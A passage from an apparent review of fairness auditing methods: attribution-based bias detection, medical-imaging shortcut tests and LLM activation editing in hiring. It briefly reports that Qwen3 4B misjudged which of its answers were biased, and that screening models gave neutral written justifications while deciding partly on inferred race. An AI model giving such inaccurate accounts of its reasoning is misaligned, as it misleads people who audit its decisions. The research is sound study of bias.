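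The cancellation ratios also need a reference point. The cancellation identity holds exactly because the networks have a linear output layer, but with so many internal values, some gaps will cancel by chance. A hundred independent gaps of similar size and random sign would have a ratio of about 0.9, so a ratio of 0.8 does not show that a network has balanced one large bias against another. Özbulak and colleagues give no ratio for networks trained without a fairness penalty, so their results do not establish whether pushing for equal outputs increases cancellation.

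## Checks on whether explanations find bias

Attribution disparities are evidence of bias only if the attributions describe what the model does. Attributions are estimates, and two methods can give quite different numbers for the same prediction. Researchers have tested how reliable they are, mostly on language models, where the input features are the words of a text.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how a model reached its prediction, as Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, define the term. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually estimate it by deleting words:

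comprehensiveness = probability for the full text − probability without the highest-ranked words

sufficiency = probability for the full text − probability for the highest-ranked words alone

Suppose a model gives a comment a 90% probability of being toxic. If deleting the three words that the explanation ranks highest lowers the probability to 30%, comprehensiveness is 60 points. If those three words on their own produce 85%, sufficiency is 5 points. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency suggest that the words ranked highest are the ones that matter to the model's prediction.

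### Detecting biased predictions

Hate-speech detection is a convenient test case because replacing one group with another in a comment should rarely change whether it is toxic. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) comes from a different team than the matching test. The researchers took comments from two collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, that mention Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. They left out comments with slurs, since a slur is legitimate evidence of toxicity. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers, and asked three small generative models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) to answer yes or no to whether each comment was toxic.

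The researchers calculated two numbers for each prediction. Reliance is the attribution to the word that names the group, or the largest attribution in absolute size if there are several such words. Individual unfairness is the average change in the predicted probability when those words name other groups. For example, if a model gives a comment about Muslims an 80% probability of being toxic, but gives the same comment 70% when it names Christians and 66% when it names Jews, the other two average 68% and the unfairness is 12 points. The researchers then calculated the correlation between reliance and unfairness for each group and verdict, and averaged the absolute values. A high average means that the explanations help identify the predictions that depend on the group.

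They tested 16 variants of common attribution methods. These are some of the results for race in Civil Comments:

| Method | Comprehensiveness, BERT | Correlation with unfairness, BERT | Correlation with unfairness, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring sign | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, overall size | 4.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
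| Integrated gradients, average | 10.68 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| DecompX | 16.08 | 0.40 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, average | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion removes a word and records how the prediction changes. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in each of the hundreds of numbers that represent a word. When the researchers combined these sensitivities for each word, taking their overall size worked much better than averaging them, which requires the method to get the direction of each effect right.

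KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did poorly on BERT and no better than chance on Qwen3 4B. This gives some reason to doubt the diagnostics that compare Shapley values between groups. But those diagnostics mostly use tables with a modest number of features, where Shapley values are easier to estimate than they are for every word in a comment.

The better methods could pick out predictions worth checking. Wang and colleagues ranked 4,000 Qwen3 4B predictions by the size of the gradient for the racial terms. The average unfairness was 5.02 points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half, so nearly all the unfairness was in the half an auditor would inspect. Asking the model whether bias had influenced its answers did not help, because the 86 answers it reported as biased were fairer on average than the rest.

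Part of the gradient result may come from the model's confidence. When confidence is near its maximum, changing any word has little effect on the prediction, so both the gradient and the measured unfairness are small. Comparing the racial terms with neutral words in the same comments would show how much of the correlation is specific to race.

The test also requires a list of words that name groups. An auditor with such a list can swap the words and measure unfairness directly, often with less computation than an explanation takes. Explanations have one advantage, which is that they can still help detect bias when the list is incomplete. For gender, detection worked almost as well when the researchers measured reliance on only a handful of pronouns, even though they measured unfairness with 222 words per gender.

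### Why faithfulness is a poor guide

In the BERT results, a method's faithfulness is unrelated to its ability to find bias. Ranking all 15 methods tested on that model by comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, and by correlation with unfairness gives a rank correlation of about −0.04. DecompX has the highest comprehensiveness but only a middling ability to find bias.

The two versions of occlusion show how this can happen. For any given word, both give an attribution of the same size, but only one keeps the sign. Both find bias well, yet the signed version has a comprehensiveness of 13.16 and the unsigned version 0.79. Without signs, the highest-ranked words include some that raise the predicted probability and some that lower it, so the effects of deleting them probably cancel out.

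Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. Faithfulness scores depend on all the words in a text, while a bias check concerns only a few. An explanation that correctly ranks an insult as the most influential word can score well even if it gives the wrong weight to "Muslim". The scores also measure the effect of deleting words, whereas unfairness is the effect of replacing the mention of one group with another.

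How easy an explanation is to interpret is also a poor guide to whether it reveals bias. In a small study, six annotators used explanations to rate how far 48 predictions relied on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with measured unfairness when they saw occlusion scores without positive or negative signs, but only 0.12 when they saw explanations from the method they found easiest to interpret.

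### Choosing and training fairer models

Attributions were less useful for choosing between models. Wang and colleagues took ordinary models and versions they had tried to debias, and ranked them by average reliance, measured on 200 or 500 validation comments. They then checked the ranking against individual unfairness on separate test comments. Measuring unfairness directly on the validation comments ranked the generative models perfectly, and no attribution method consistently matched this approach. The researchers suggest that debiasing changes the attributions, so the same level of reliance can mean different things in different models. Comparisons of attribution disparity between training methods may have the same problem.

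Group gaps were even harder to predict. Neither the attributions nor gaps measured on the validation comments predicted gaps in accuracy or error rates on the test comments better than chance. Reducing bias on one measure could also increase it on another. Training BERT on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped cut individual unfairness for race from 3.2 points to 0.5, but widened the gap in false-negative rates from 10 points to 18.

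For their third question, the researchers used attributions in training to penalize reliance on words that name a group. They chose the strength of the penalty to balance accuracy and fairness on validation data. The penalty consistently narrowed the gap in false-negative rates. With one version of integrated gradients, BERT's gap for race fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. However, the gap in accuracy between the groups grew from 1.6 to 3.3 points, even in the models the researchers had selected to keep it small.

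Training a model with a penalty on large attributions could hide its bias from the explanations without reducing it, so the researchers repeated the detection test on models trained this way. Occlusion and most methods based on overall size still detected the unfair predictions. Attention became much less informative, especially when the penalty had also used attention. An auditor should therefore use a different attribution method from the one used in training.

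These results come from models that are small by current standards. The researchers excluded models that reason step by step before answering, because the attributions for those models went mainly to the intermediate reasoning rather than the comment.

### Preferences with nothing behind them

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested how often attribution methods highlight a word that the model has no reason to use, which the correlations above do not show. They generated sequences of 20 items, such as randomly ordered full stops and commas, and assigned the labels at random so that there was nothing to learn. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, and the models performed at chance level. Six attribution methods then picked the most important item in each of 1,000 test sequences.

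Without bias, the top-ranked item would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence. The researchers measured departures from this pattern on a scale from 0 to 1. For sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient method scored 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT. It strongly favoured the start of the sequence with ModernBERT, whereas BERT's explanations mostly favoured the end. Integrated gradients scored only 0.11 with BERT and 0.16 with ModernBERT, but tended to rank full stops above commas with ModernBERT. A randomisation test showed that sampling noise could not explain the patterns.

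A model trained on random labels can still learn arbitrary preferences, and a faithful explanation should reveal them. Consistent with this, some of the preferences in the explanations differed between copies of the same model. But the explanation methods also disagreed about the same copy, so the model cannot be the only source. The method that differed most from the others was usually also the furthest from an even distribution.

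Faithfulness scores did not reveal the problem. On sequences of punctuation marks, the plain gradient method and the other methods all had sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores of about zero, because deleting items makes no difference to a model that has learned nothing from them. A sufficiency of zero normally counts as a good result.

Such preferences can cause false alarms. Suppose a method ranks the first word highest in 40% of texts, whatever that word is, and half of all texts begin with "he" or "she". A tester would then find a gendered word at the top of about 20% of explanations even if the model ignored gender. Comparing two sentences that are identical except that one has "he" where the other has "she" removes the effect of position, but the method may still favor one of the words. A tester can estimate the false-alarm rate by training a copy of the model on shuffled labels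 and counting how often the method highlights gendered words when explaining that copy's outputs.

That estimate may be too high for a model that has learned its task. Kamp and colleagues also trained the models to recognise statements about causes, which the models did almost perfectly. The researchers presented the three sentences of each text in every possible order and found only mild preferences for position. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence, and ModernBERT's scores for position were between 0.01 and 0.11. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because there were three positions instead of 20.

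### Four mechanisms of failure

Attributions can also mislead auditors because of the data or the people who control the model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* identifies four causes: sparse data about minorities, manipulation, proxies that receive the attribution that belongs to a protected attribute, and changes in the data that make attributions less reliable.

Sparse data can make explanations less accurate for a minority. A popular method called LIME makes small changes to a person's inputs, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to the results. The fit may be poor for people unlike those in the training data. The survey cites a 2020 study of healthcare predictions in which explanations from both LIME and Shapley values were less accurate and less stable for minority patients.

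A group's small share of the training data may not be the main cause of less accurate explanations for that group. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated two groups and measured how accurately LIME reproduced a model's behaviour for each. The gap widened when the training data lacked part of the disadvantaged group's range on one feature, when that feature predicted the outcome differently in the two groups, and when the model lacked a relevant feature. They also varied the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, but they do not list a small share among the causes of a wider gap.

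Explanations can differ in quality between genders even when the data are perfectly balanced. Dhaini and colleagues compared explanations for texts about men and women, using six attribution methods, five language models and seven measures of quality. Of 5,040 comparisons, 72% showed a statistically significant difference and 55% showed one of at least modest size. They also trained two models from scratch on pairs of sentences that were identical except for gendered words, and more than 80% of the comparisons for those models showed a significant difference. They conclude that the attribution methods are partly responsible. However, those two models were trained to identify the gender, so their training favored processing the two versions differently. In the main experiments, different methods often agreed on which gender had the more faithful explanations, which suggests that the models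 contributed too.

Manipulation is a separate risk, because someone who controls a model can make its explanations look fairer than its decisions.

Proxies make it harder to attribute a model's output to its inputs, even when everyone is honest. Suppose a lender's model adds 10 points for members of group A, subtracts 10 for members of group B and ignores where people live. The groups are the same size, so the average score is zero. In group A, 90% of people live in the north, and in group B, 90% live in the south. An applicant from group A who lives in the north scores 10.

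To compute Shapley values, the analyst needs the expected score when only one feature is known. Conditional averaging estimates this from people who share the known value. Among people in the north, 90% score 10 and 10% score −10, so the average is 8. If location comes first, location gets 8 points and group gets the remaining 2. If group comes first, group gets all 10. Averaging the two orders gives 6 points to group and 4 to location, even though the model does not use location.

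Marginal averaging instead fills in the unknown feature from the whole population, whatever the known value. Location then gets nothing. The table adds a second model that gives 10 points to people in the north, subtracts 10 in the south and ignores group:

| Model uses | Averaging | Attribution to group | Attribution to location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | Marginal | 10 | 0 |
| Group only | Conditional | 6 | 4 |
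| Location only | Marginal | 0 | 10 |
| Location only | Conditional | 4 | 6 |

With marginal averaging, the second model looks neutral if the tester checks only the attribution to group, even though its average score is 8 in group A and −8 in group B. Conditional averaging reveals a connection with group, but it attributes 4 points to a feature that the model ignores or never receives as input.

In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) derives the general formula behind the example and argues for marginal averaging, saying that conditional averaging treats a correlation as a cause. However, marginal averaging evaluates the model on unrealistic combinations, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) recommend choosing between the two methods according to purpose. For an audit, marginal averaging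 is better at identifying the input that the model uses, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains using body mass index and weight. The auditor must then check separately whether that input is a proxy. The inspector described earlier can make this check, and would achieve an AUC of 0.90 for the model that uses only location.

Attributions also go out of date. In the earlier lending example, average incomes of 50 and 30 produced an attribution disparity of 20 points. If the second group's average income rises to 40, the disparity falls to 10 points, even though the model is the same. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites research on credit scoring in which explanations went out of date faster for minority groups, so that advice on how to qualify for a loan stopped working. How fast explanations go out of date depends on how quickly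 each group's circumstances change. Recomputing the attributions on recent applicants corrects the disparity figure but does not help people who already acted on old advice.

### When a second test is necessary

Attributions are best used to choose which of a model's predictions to examine. A false alarm then wastes only some time, and the auditor can confirm a real problem by changing the input. Auditors should choose an attribution method based on how well it finds known unfairness in similar data, since neither faithfulness scores nor readability predicts this. Developers can also reasonably penalise a model's reliance on certain features during training, provided that they judge the result by the model's outputs and by an explanation method that was not used in the training.

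A claim that a model discriminates because of a particular feature needs stronger evidence than an attribution, which could reflect a correlated feature, an artifact of the method or a poor approximation for that group. Changing the feature, or altering the model so that it can't use the information, tests the claim more directly. Choosing between models also calls for direct tests, which worked better than attributions in the hate-speech experiments.

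Small attribution disparities do not prove that a model is fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says audits based on explanations alone give "a lower bound on fairness, not a certificate". Even "lower bound" is too strong, because a model that passes may be less fair than its explanations suggest.

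## Experiments that change what a model encodes

A tester who suspects that a lender's model relies on postcode can change an applicant's postcode and run the model again. An X-ray has no field for age, sex or race to change, but neural networks can infer all three from the image, and the internal numbers a network uses to compute its diagnosis can encode them. To find out whether the diagnosis depends on this information, researchers alter the network itself.

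### Encoding and use

Researchers use a probe to measure whether a trained network encodes an attribute such as age. They freeze the network, record the numbers in its last internal layer for many patients, and train a small new classifier, the probe, to predict age from those numbers. If the probe predicts age better than chance, the network encodes age.

Suppose a network summarises each chest X-ray by the size of the heart, z₁, and the wear on the spine, z₂, and scores patients for an enlarged heart with

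score = 3z₁ + w × z₂

A probe can recover age from z₂ whether w is 0 or 2, because the probe doesn't use the network's formula. If w is 0, the network encodes age but doesn't use it. If w is 2, an older patient gets a higher score than a younger one with the same heart.

In this example, anyone could look up w. Real networks have hundreds of internal numbers, most of which mix several kinds of information, and heart size may vary with age. Comparing scores between age groups doesn't show whether the model uses age, since older patients may score higher because more of them are ill. An experimenter can instead weaken the information about age, disturb everything else as little as possible, and check whether the decisions change. Many of the detectors in ShortKit-ML only check whether a model encodes such information, without running this test.

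It is also hard to show that a network does *not* encode an attribute. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that plots of the main patterns in the models' embeddings showed no sign of patients' protected attributes, yet simple classifiers recovered those attributes from the same embeddings.

### Turning the encoding up and down

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, proposed an experiment called ShorT. They count the use of an attribute as a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. For a network that detects effusion (fluid around the lungs), the test for age works like this:

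1. Train the network to detect effusion, and measure how accurately a probe predicts age from its last internal layer.
2. Add a second output that predicts age from the same layer, and train both outputs together. A positive setting makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative setting makes them discard it.
3. Repeat this with 25 settings and five random starting points for each, which gives 125 networks.
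4. Discard the networks that have become too inaccurate. For the rest, compute the rank correlation between the strength of the encoding and the unfairness of the predictions.

Unfairness here means how quickly true-positive and false-positive rates change with age, a version of equalized odds for a continuous attribute. The probe on the ordinary effusion network estimated age with an average error of 11.9 years. The error was 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age and 13.6 years when guessing the average age for everyone, so the ordinary network encoded age only weakly.

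Brown and colleagues also removed some patients from the training data to widen or eliminate the age difference between people with and without effusion. They applied the test to two other conditions as well. In this table, a positive correlation means networks with a stronger encoding were less fair.

| Condition and attribute | Average age difference, with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
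|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age, widened difference | 11.2 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, age, balanced data | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |
| Enlarged heart, race | not applicable | 0.47 | below 0.001 |

The result for race comes from detecting cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in X-rays from CheXpert, a public Stanford collection. Across the 25 settings, with five runs of each, the correlation between the encoding of race and violations of equalized odds was 0.469. Some of the networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so it was possible to reduce the original's unfairness without losing accuracy.

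The effusion experiments show most clearly that encoding an attribute differs from using it. Brown and colleagues compared networks that encoded age about equally strongly, with probe errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The average disparity was 1.6% per decade of age for networks trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on the data with the widened age difference, which the probe errors would not have revealed.

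In the acne case, the network encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, but changing the encoding had no statistically significant effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues conclude that something else mainly caused the gap, perhaps a shortage of older patients with acne or a difference in how acne looks on them. However, the acne correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that was taken as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. The two results fall on either side of the usual significance threshold, so the acne experiment does not rule out a small effect.

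ShorT shows whether shortcut learning is present, but not how much harm it does. It also tests a training method rather than an existing network, because all 125 networks are newly trained. A developer with the training data can run it, but a hospital that has bought a finished product usually cannot.

### Fair at one hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a much larger collection of networks, 3,456 in all, on chest X-rays from Boston and then tested them on images from elsewhere. The networks covered four prediction tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. The researchers also ran similar experiments on images of skin and eyes. Their fairness gap is the difference between groups in how often a network makes the kind of error that delays treatment, such as calling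 a sick patient healthy.

The gaps reached 30 percentage points between age groups and tended to be larger in networks that encoded the attribute more strongly. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks that judged whether an X-ray was free of disease, 0.71 for race in those that detected effusion, and 0.59 for sex in those that detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). This is consistent with the equal probe readings in the effusion experiments, because those came from networks trained on different data. Yang and colleagues compared networks trained on the same data for the same task, a setting in which ShorT also showed correlations. But their networks differed in training settings such as the learning rate, which could have affected encoding and fairness separately.

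Their experiments with different training methods are better evidence that networks use the group information they encode. When predicting cardiomegaly, ordinary networks had a 20-point gap in false-negative rates between patients aged 80 and over and those aged 18 to 40. Two methods closed the gap while keeping a similar AUC. GroupDRO minimises the loss for the worst-performing group, and DANN trains the network so that a second classifier can't recover the group from its internal representations. However, in recognising disease-free X-rays, networks with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups, as one would expect from the impossibility theorems.

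Yang and colleagues then ran the networks on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness was less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the new images, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak.

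A simple identity explains how this can happen:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + (change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate)

A test at the old hospital measures only the first term on the right. In one example, a network trained on the Stanford images called sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate when tested at Stanford. On the Boston images, the same network's error rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points between them.

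Different base rates at the new hospital would not by themselves explain a change in error rates. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) prove that if a network's internal numbers have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label, the distributions still match when only the base rates change. So something else must have changed between the hospitals, such as the scanners, the severity of the disease or the labelling. The decision thresholds may also have contributed, because Yang and colleagues chose them separately for each data set. A change in base rates alone can, however, break demographic parity. In simulations by Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, networks made to satisfy demographic parity on data with equal base rates developed a gap of 0.19 between the groups' rates of positive predictions when the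 base rates diverged.

A fairness score from one site therefore depends on the network, the population and the threshold. A hospital that adopts the network has to measure the score again on its own patients, and Yang and colleagues recommend that it keep monitoring each group's results.

If a developer has no data yet from the new site, the strength of the encoding may help them choose a network. Across 42 combinations of new data set, task and attribute, picking the network that encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps on average than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston. All the candidates had to be nearly as accurate as the best ordinary network, so this result does not justify removing the attribute when doing so makes a network much less accurate.

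### Equal rates through unequal treatment

Networks can also satisfy a group-fairness criterion by encoding the protected attribute more strongly. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, studied a common way of enforcing demographic parity, which adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = λ × (average output in group 1 − average output in group 0)²

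They trained networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using 72 pairs of attributes. In one pair, the network predicts whether a person is smiling and should do so at equal rates for young and old. For each pair, they used 12 values of λ and then trained a probe to predict the protected attribute. In 71 of the 72 pairs, the probe became more accurate as the penalty grew stronger, and the trend was statistically significant in 62 of them. When the task was to predict whether a face was labelled attractive, with sex as the protected attribute, the probe's accuracy rose by more than eight percentage points to 98%.

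This makes sense if base rates differ. According to earlier work that Lohaus and colleagues cite, the most accurate way to limit the gap in positive predictions is to use a separate threshold for each group. A network that doesn't receive the group as an input can approximate this only by inferring the group from the photograph.

To test whether the networks behaved this way, the researchers built one that does so openly. It has one output, f, for the task and another, g, which is close to 1 for men and 0 for women. The decision is positive if

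f + a₁g + a₂ > 0

With a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0, a woman needs a task score above 0 and a man needs one above −2. Lohaus and colleagues found values of a₁ and a₂ that made this formula match the penalised networks' decisions about as closely as a second penalised network with a different random start did. They then replaced each person's g with the typical value for the other sex. This changed up to 30% of decisions for the fairest networks in the attractiveness task, whereas retraining with a new random start changed only about 7%.

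The evidence was weaker in other tasks. In the smiling task, the penalty barely narrowed the gap, few decisions changed, and the researchers could not tell whether the network treated the groups differently. They also did not test methods, such as DANN, that try to remove group information from the network's internal representations.

A report on approval rates would show the improvement but not the imbalance in input use that the attempt to equalise the outputs had created.

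It also raises a legal question. US law distinguishes disparate impact, where an apparently neutral practice substantially harms a protected group, from disparate treatment, where a decision-maker treats people differently because of their group. Disparate treatment can be unlawful even when it is meant to remedy disparate impact. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, forbids using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

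Lohaus and colleagues argue that the formula with g plainly breaks this rule. They also argue that courts accept systematic differences in the treatment of similar people as evidence of intent, so a penalised network that makes the same decisions is likely to be unlawful too. Their argument assumes that people with equal task scores really are similar. An employer could reply that the task score comes from biased labels, such as past managers' ratings, so equal scores do not mean equal merit. Legal scholars disagree about fairness constraints more generally. Some consider building fairness into a model's design the safest course, while one has argued that using racial data with any fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently.

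### What removal costs

These studies are two to four years old. More recent experiments have tested what happens when a method successfully removes the protected attribute, and the results complicate the case for removing it.

In the earlier lending example, each group has 100 applicants, and 50 in group 1 and 30 in group 2 would repay. If the model's internal numbers contain no information about the group, their distribution is the same in both groups, and so is the approval rate. If the model approves 40 people in each group, it rejects 10 good borrowers in group 1 and approves 10 bad ones in group 2, even if it ranks everyone perfectly within each group. The true-positive rates are 40/50 and 30/30, so removing the information has caused the model to violate equal opportunity. In general, when approval rates are equal, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference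 in base rates, which is 0.2 here.

Parikh and colleagues distinguish this kind of removal from a milder one that makes the internal numbers alike only among people with the same label. The milder version leads to equalized odds and allows approval rates to differ. They compared both with ordinary training on five tabular data sets and two X-ray tasks. These are two of the results, after the researchers had discarded half the positive cases in one group to widen the difference in base rates:

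| Data | Training | Probe AUC | Gap in positive predictions | Equalized-odds gap | Task AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Dutch census | Removal for everyone | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Dutch census | Removal within each label | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | Removal for everyone | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
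| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | Removal within each label | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

On the census data, removing the attribute for everyone created a large disparity in error rates and made the predictions much worse. On the X-rays, both kinds of removal reduced the disparity almost without worsening the predictions, which agrees with the Boston results. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier methods helped partly because they didn't remove the attribute completely. They recommend reducing the encoding to the minimum needed for accurate and fair prediction.

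Removing group information within each label can also remove information about how ill patients are. If one group's patients tend to have more severe disease than another group's patients with the same label, the method has to give people with different severity the same internal numbers.

### Shortcut or shared biology

Many developers of medical software now start from a foundation model, a large network that turns any image into a list of numbers, and train only a small classifier on those numbers. Removing information about age from the numbers usually makes the diagnosis less accurate. This may be because the classifier was using age as a clue to the disease, or because the removal also erased signs of the disease itself. Ageing and glaucoma, for example, both change the optic disc at the back of the eye, so removing signs of ageing may also remove signs of glaucoma.

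*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) distinguishes between the explanations by pairing each patient with the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Within these pairs, age and sex no longer help to predict the disease. If removing age and sex from the model's encoding still reduces accuracy more than removing randomly reassigned ages and sexes does, the disease and the demographic attributes share signs in the image.

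Sharma applied the test to six foundation models in 12 combinations of model and diagnosis. Removing age and sex lowered AUC every time, by up to 0.09. After matching, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest that the test can reliably detect. Sharma concludes that the classifiers had been relying on demographic shortcuts. PAPILA, a small set of eye images, had too few patients to match on sex as well as age. On other datasets, matching on age alone left small losses in four combinations, which disappeared when the pairs also had the same sex.

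Here too, how strongly a model encoded an attribute was a poor guide to how much it relied on that attribute. On PAPILA, DINOv2 encoded age about half as strongly as RETFound, a specialised eye model, but lost more accuracy when Sharma removed age and sex.

The experiment also showed a change that did not appear in the accuracy score. Sharma fine-tuned RETFound on PAPILA, where the healthy patients are younger than those with glaucoma. The AUC stayed at about 0.83, but among healthy eyes the correlation between the glaucoma score and age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Since none of these patients had glaucoma, a higher rate of disease among older people cannot explain the correlation.

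Sharma's conclusion that shared biology played no detectable part is less secure. When he planted a strong overlap between disease and age in the numbers for one set of eye images, removing age and sex lowered AUC by 0.125 across all patients but by only 0.007 in the matched test. The retrained classifier had recovered much of the lost signal from related numbers, so the test could miss a moderate overlap in real data. "Shortcut" here also covers any reliance on age as a predictor, including reliance that might improve a diagnosis.

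Removal can be incomplete. After Sharma removed age from the PAPILA features, linear probes did no better than chance, but a small neural network still predicted whether a patient was 60 or over with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.80. A developer should therefore test the edited features with a probe at least as flexible as the classifier that will use them.

Even so, removing only the information that linear classifiers can read may affect fairness. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed such information about sex, race and age from the embeddings of CheXpert X-rays. Afterwards, the share of sick patients called healthy differed less between age groups. The removal did not make it harder for an attacker to work out whose X-rays were in the training data.

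### A fair classifier on biased features

Developers often reuse the internal layers of a network and train a new final layer, or head, for their own purposes. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026), which presents a toolkit for monitoring networks' internal numbers, tests whether a fair network stays fair when its head is replaced in this way.

The main experiment uses networks trained on CelebA to predict whether a person has blond hair. Blond men are rare in the training data, so a network can do well overall by treating male faces as not blond. The usual check is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women. Worst-group accuracy was 43.9% with ordinary training and 86.3% with GroupDRO, so by this measure GroupDRO seems to have solved the problem.

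Deng and colleagues then froze the GroupDRO network's internal layers and trained a new head on the original, unbalanced data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% they got by doing the same with the ordinary network. A probe also predicted sex from the frozen layers with 92.5% accuracy. GroupDRO's original high score didn't reveal that a new head could bring the old disparity back. Deng and colleagues stress that these results don't show that GroupDRO's original head relied on sex.

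BiasFlow also includes three measures of the internal numbers:

- *IBMI* compares the direction from the average non-blond face to the average blond one with the direction from the average female face to the average male one. With two classes, it is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so 1 means that the two directions coincide.
- *W-IBMI* compares men and women with the same hair colour. It is the squared distance between their averages, divided by the number of internal features and averaged over the hair colours.
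- *AblGap* removes the male–female direction from the features and records how differently this changes accuracy in two groups.

IBMI can be high just because two attributes are correlated in the data. If most blond people in the data are women, the average man and the average woman differ in hair colour, and the two directions will be similar even if the network has learned nothing else about sex. W-IBMI avoids this problem, but its value depends on the scale of the features, and two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. AblGap does not show whether removing the direction helped or hurt.

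The researchers also trained networks with a penalty that is nearly identical to W-IBMI. Like the attribution penalties for medical images, it acts on how a network reaches its output. A low W-IBMI after such training shows only that the training worked as intended, so the test with a new head is better evidence. Adding the penalty to GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy with a new head from 40.7% to 64.1% and lowered the probe's accuracy to 72.2%. The protection did not last when the whole network was trained for 30 more rounds on the unbalanced data. Worst-group accuracy was then 44.4% with the penalty and 42.6% without it.

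Deng and colleagues ran further experiments on pictures of cars and birds with misleading backgrounds, and on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. For ImageNet, they added a watermark to half the training images so that the cue was known. Ordinary networks and networks trained with the penalty both classified about 76.0% of unaltered images correctly. On watermarked test images, accuracy was 52.6% for the ordinary networks and 75.6% for those trained with the penalty. W-IBMI was 0.113 and AblGap was 0.161 with ordinary training, and both were 0.001 or less with the penalty.

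Here the internal measures revealed a sensitivity that accuracy on normal images did not. But the penalty had directly reduced W-IBMI, and anyone who suspected the watermark could have found the same problem by testing watermarked images. Because all three measures require labels for the suspected attribute, they have not yet been shown to detect a reliance that nobody suspected.

### Editing a language model

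Researchers can intervene more precisely in language models by changing a model's internal numbers while it processes text. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this to models that screened job applicants. Before the intervention, when the prompt included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by race or gender by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants.

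At each layer, the researchers averaged the model's internal numbers separately for texts about each of two groups and used the difference between the averages as the direction for race or gender. They then set the model's numbers for every applicant to the midpoint along that direction. If texts about white people average 6 along it and texts about Black people average 2, the edit sets every applicant to 4. After the edit, the differences in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always fell below 2.5.

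The edit also helped explain a less obvious bias. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. The models' decisions still differed between the two groups, though their written reasoning gave neutral justifications. Colleges differ in more than race, so the disparity could have had another cause. But neutralising the race direction, which the researchers had derived from a separate set of artificial texts, greatly reduced the disparity. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and used it in their decisions.

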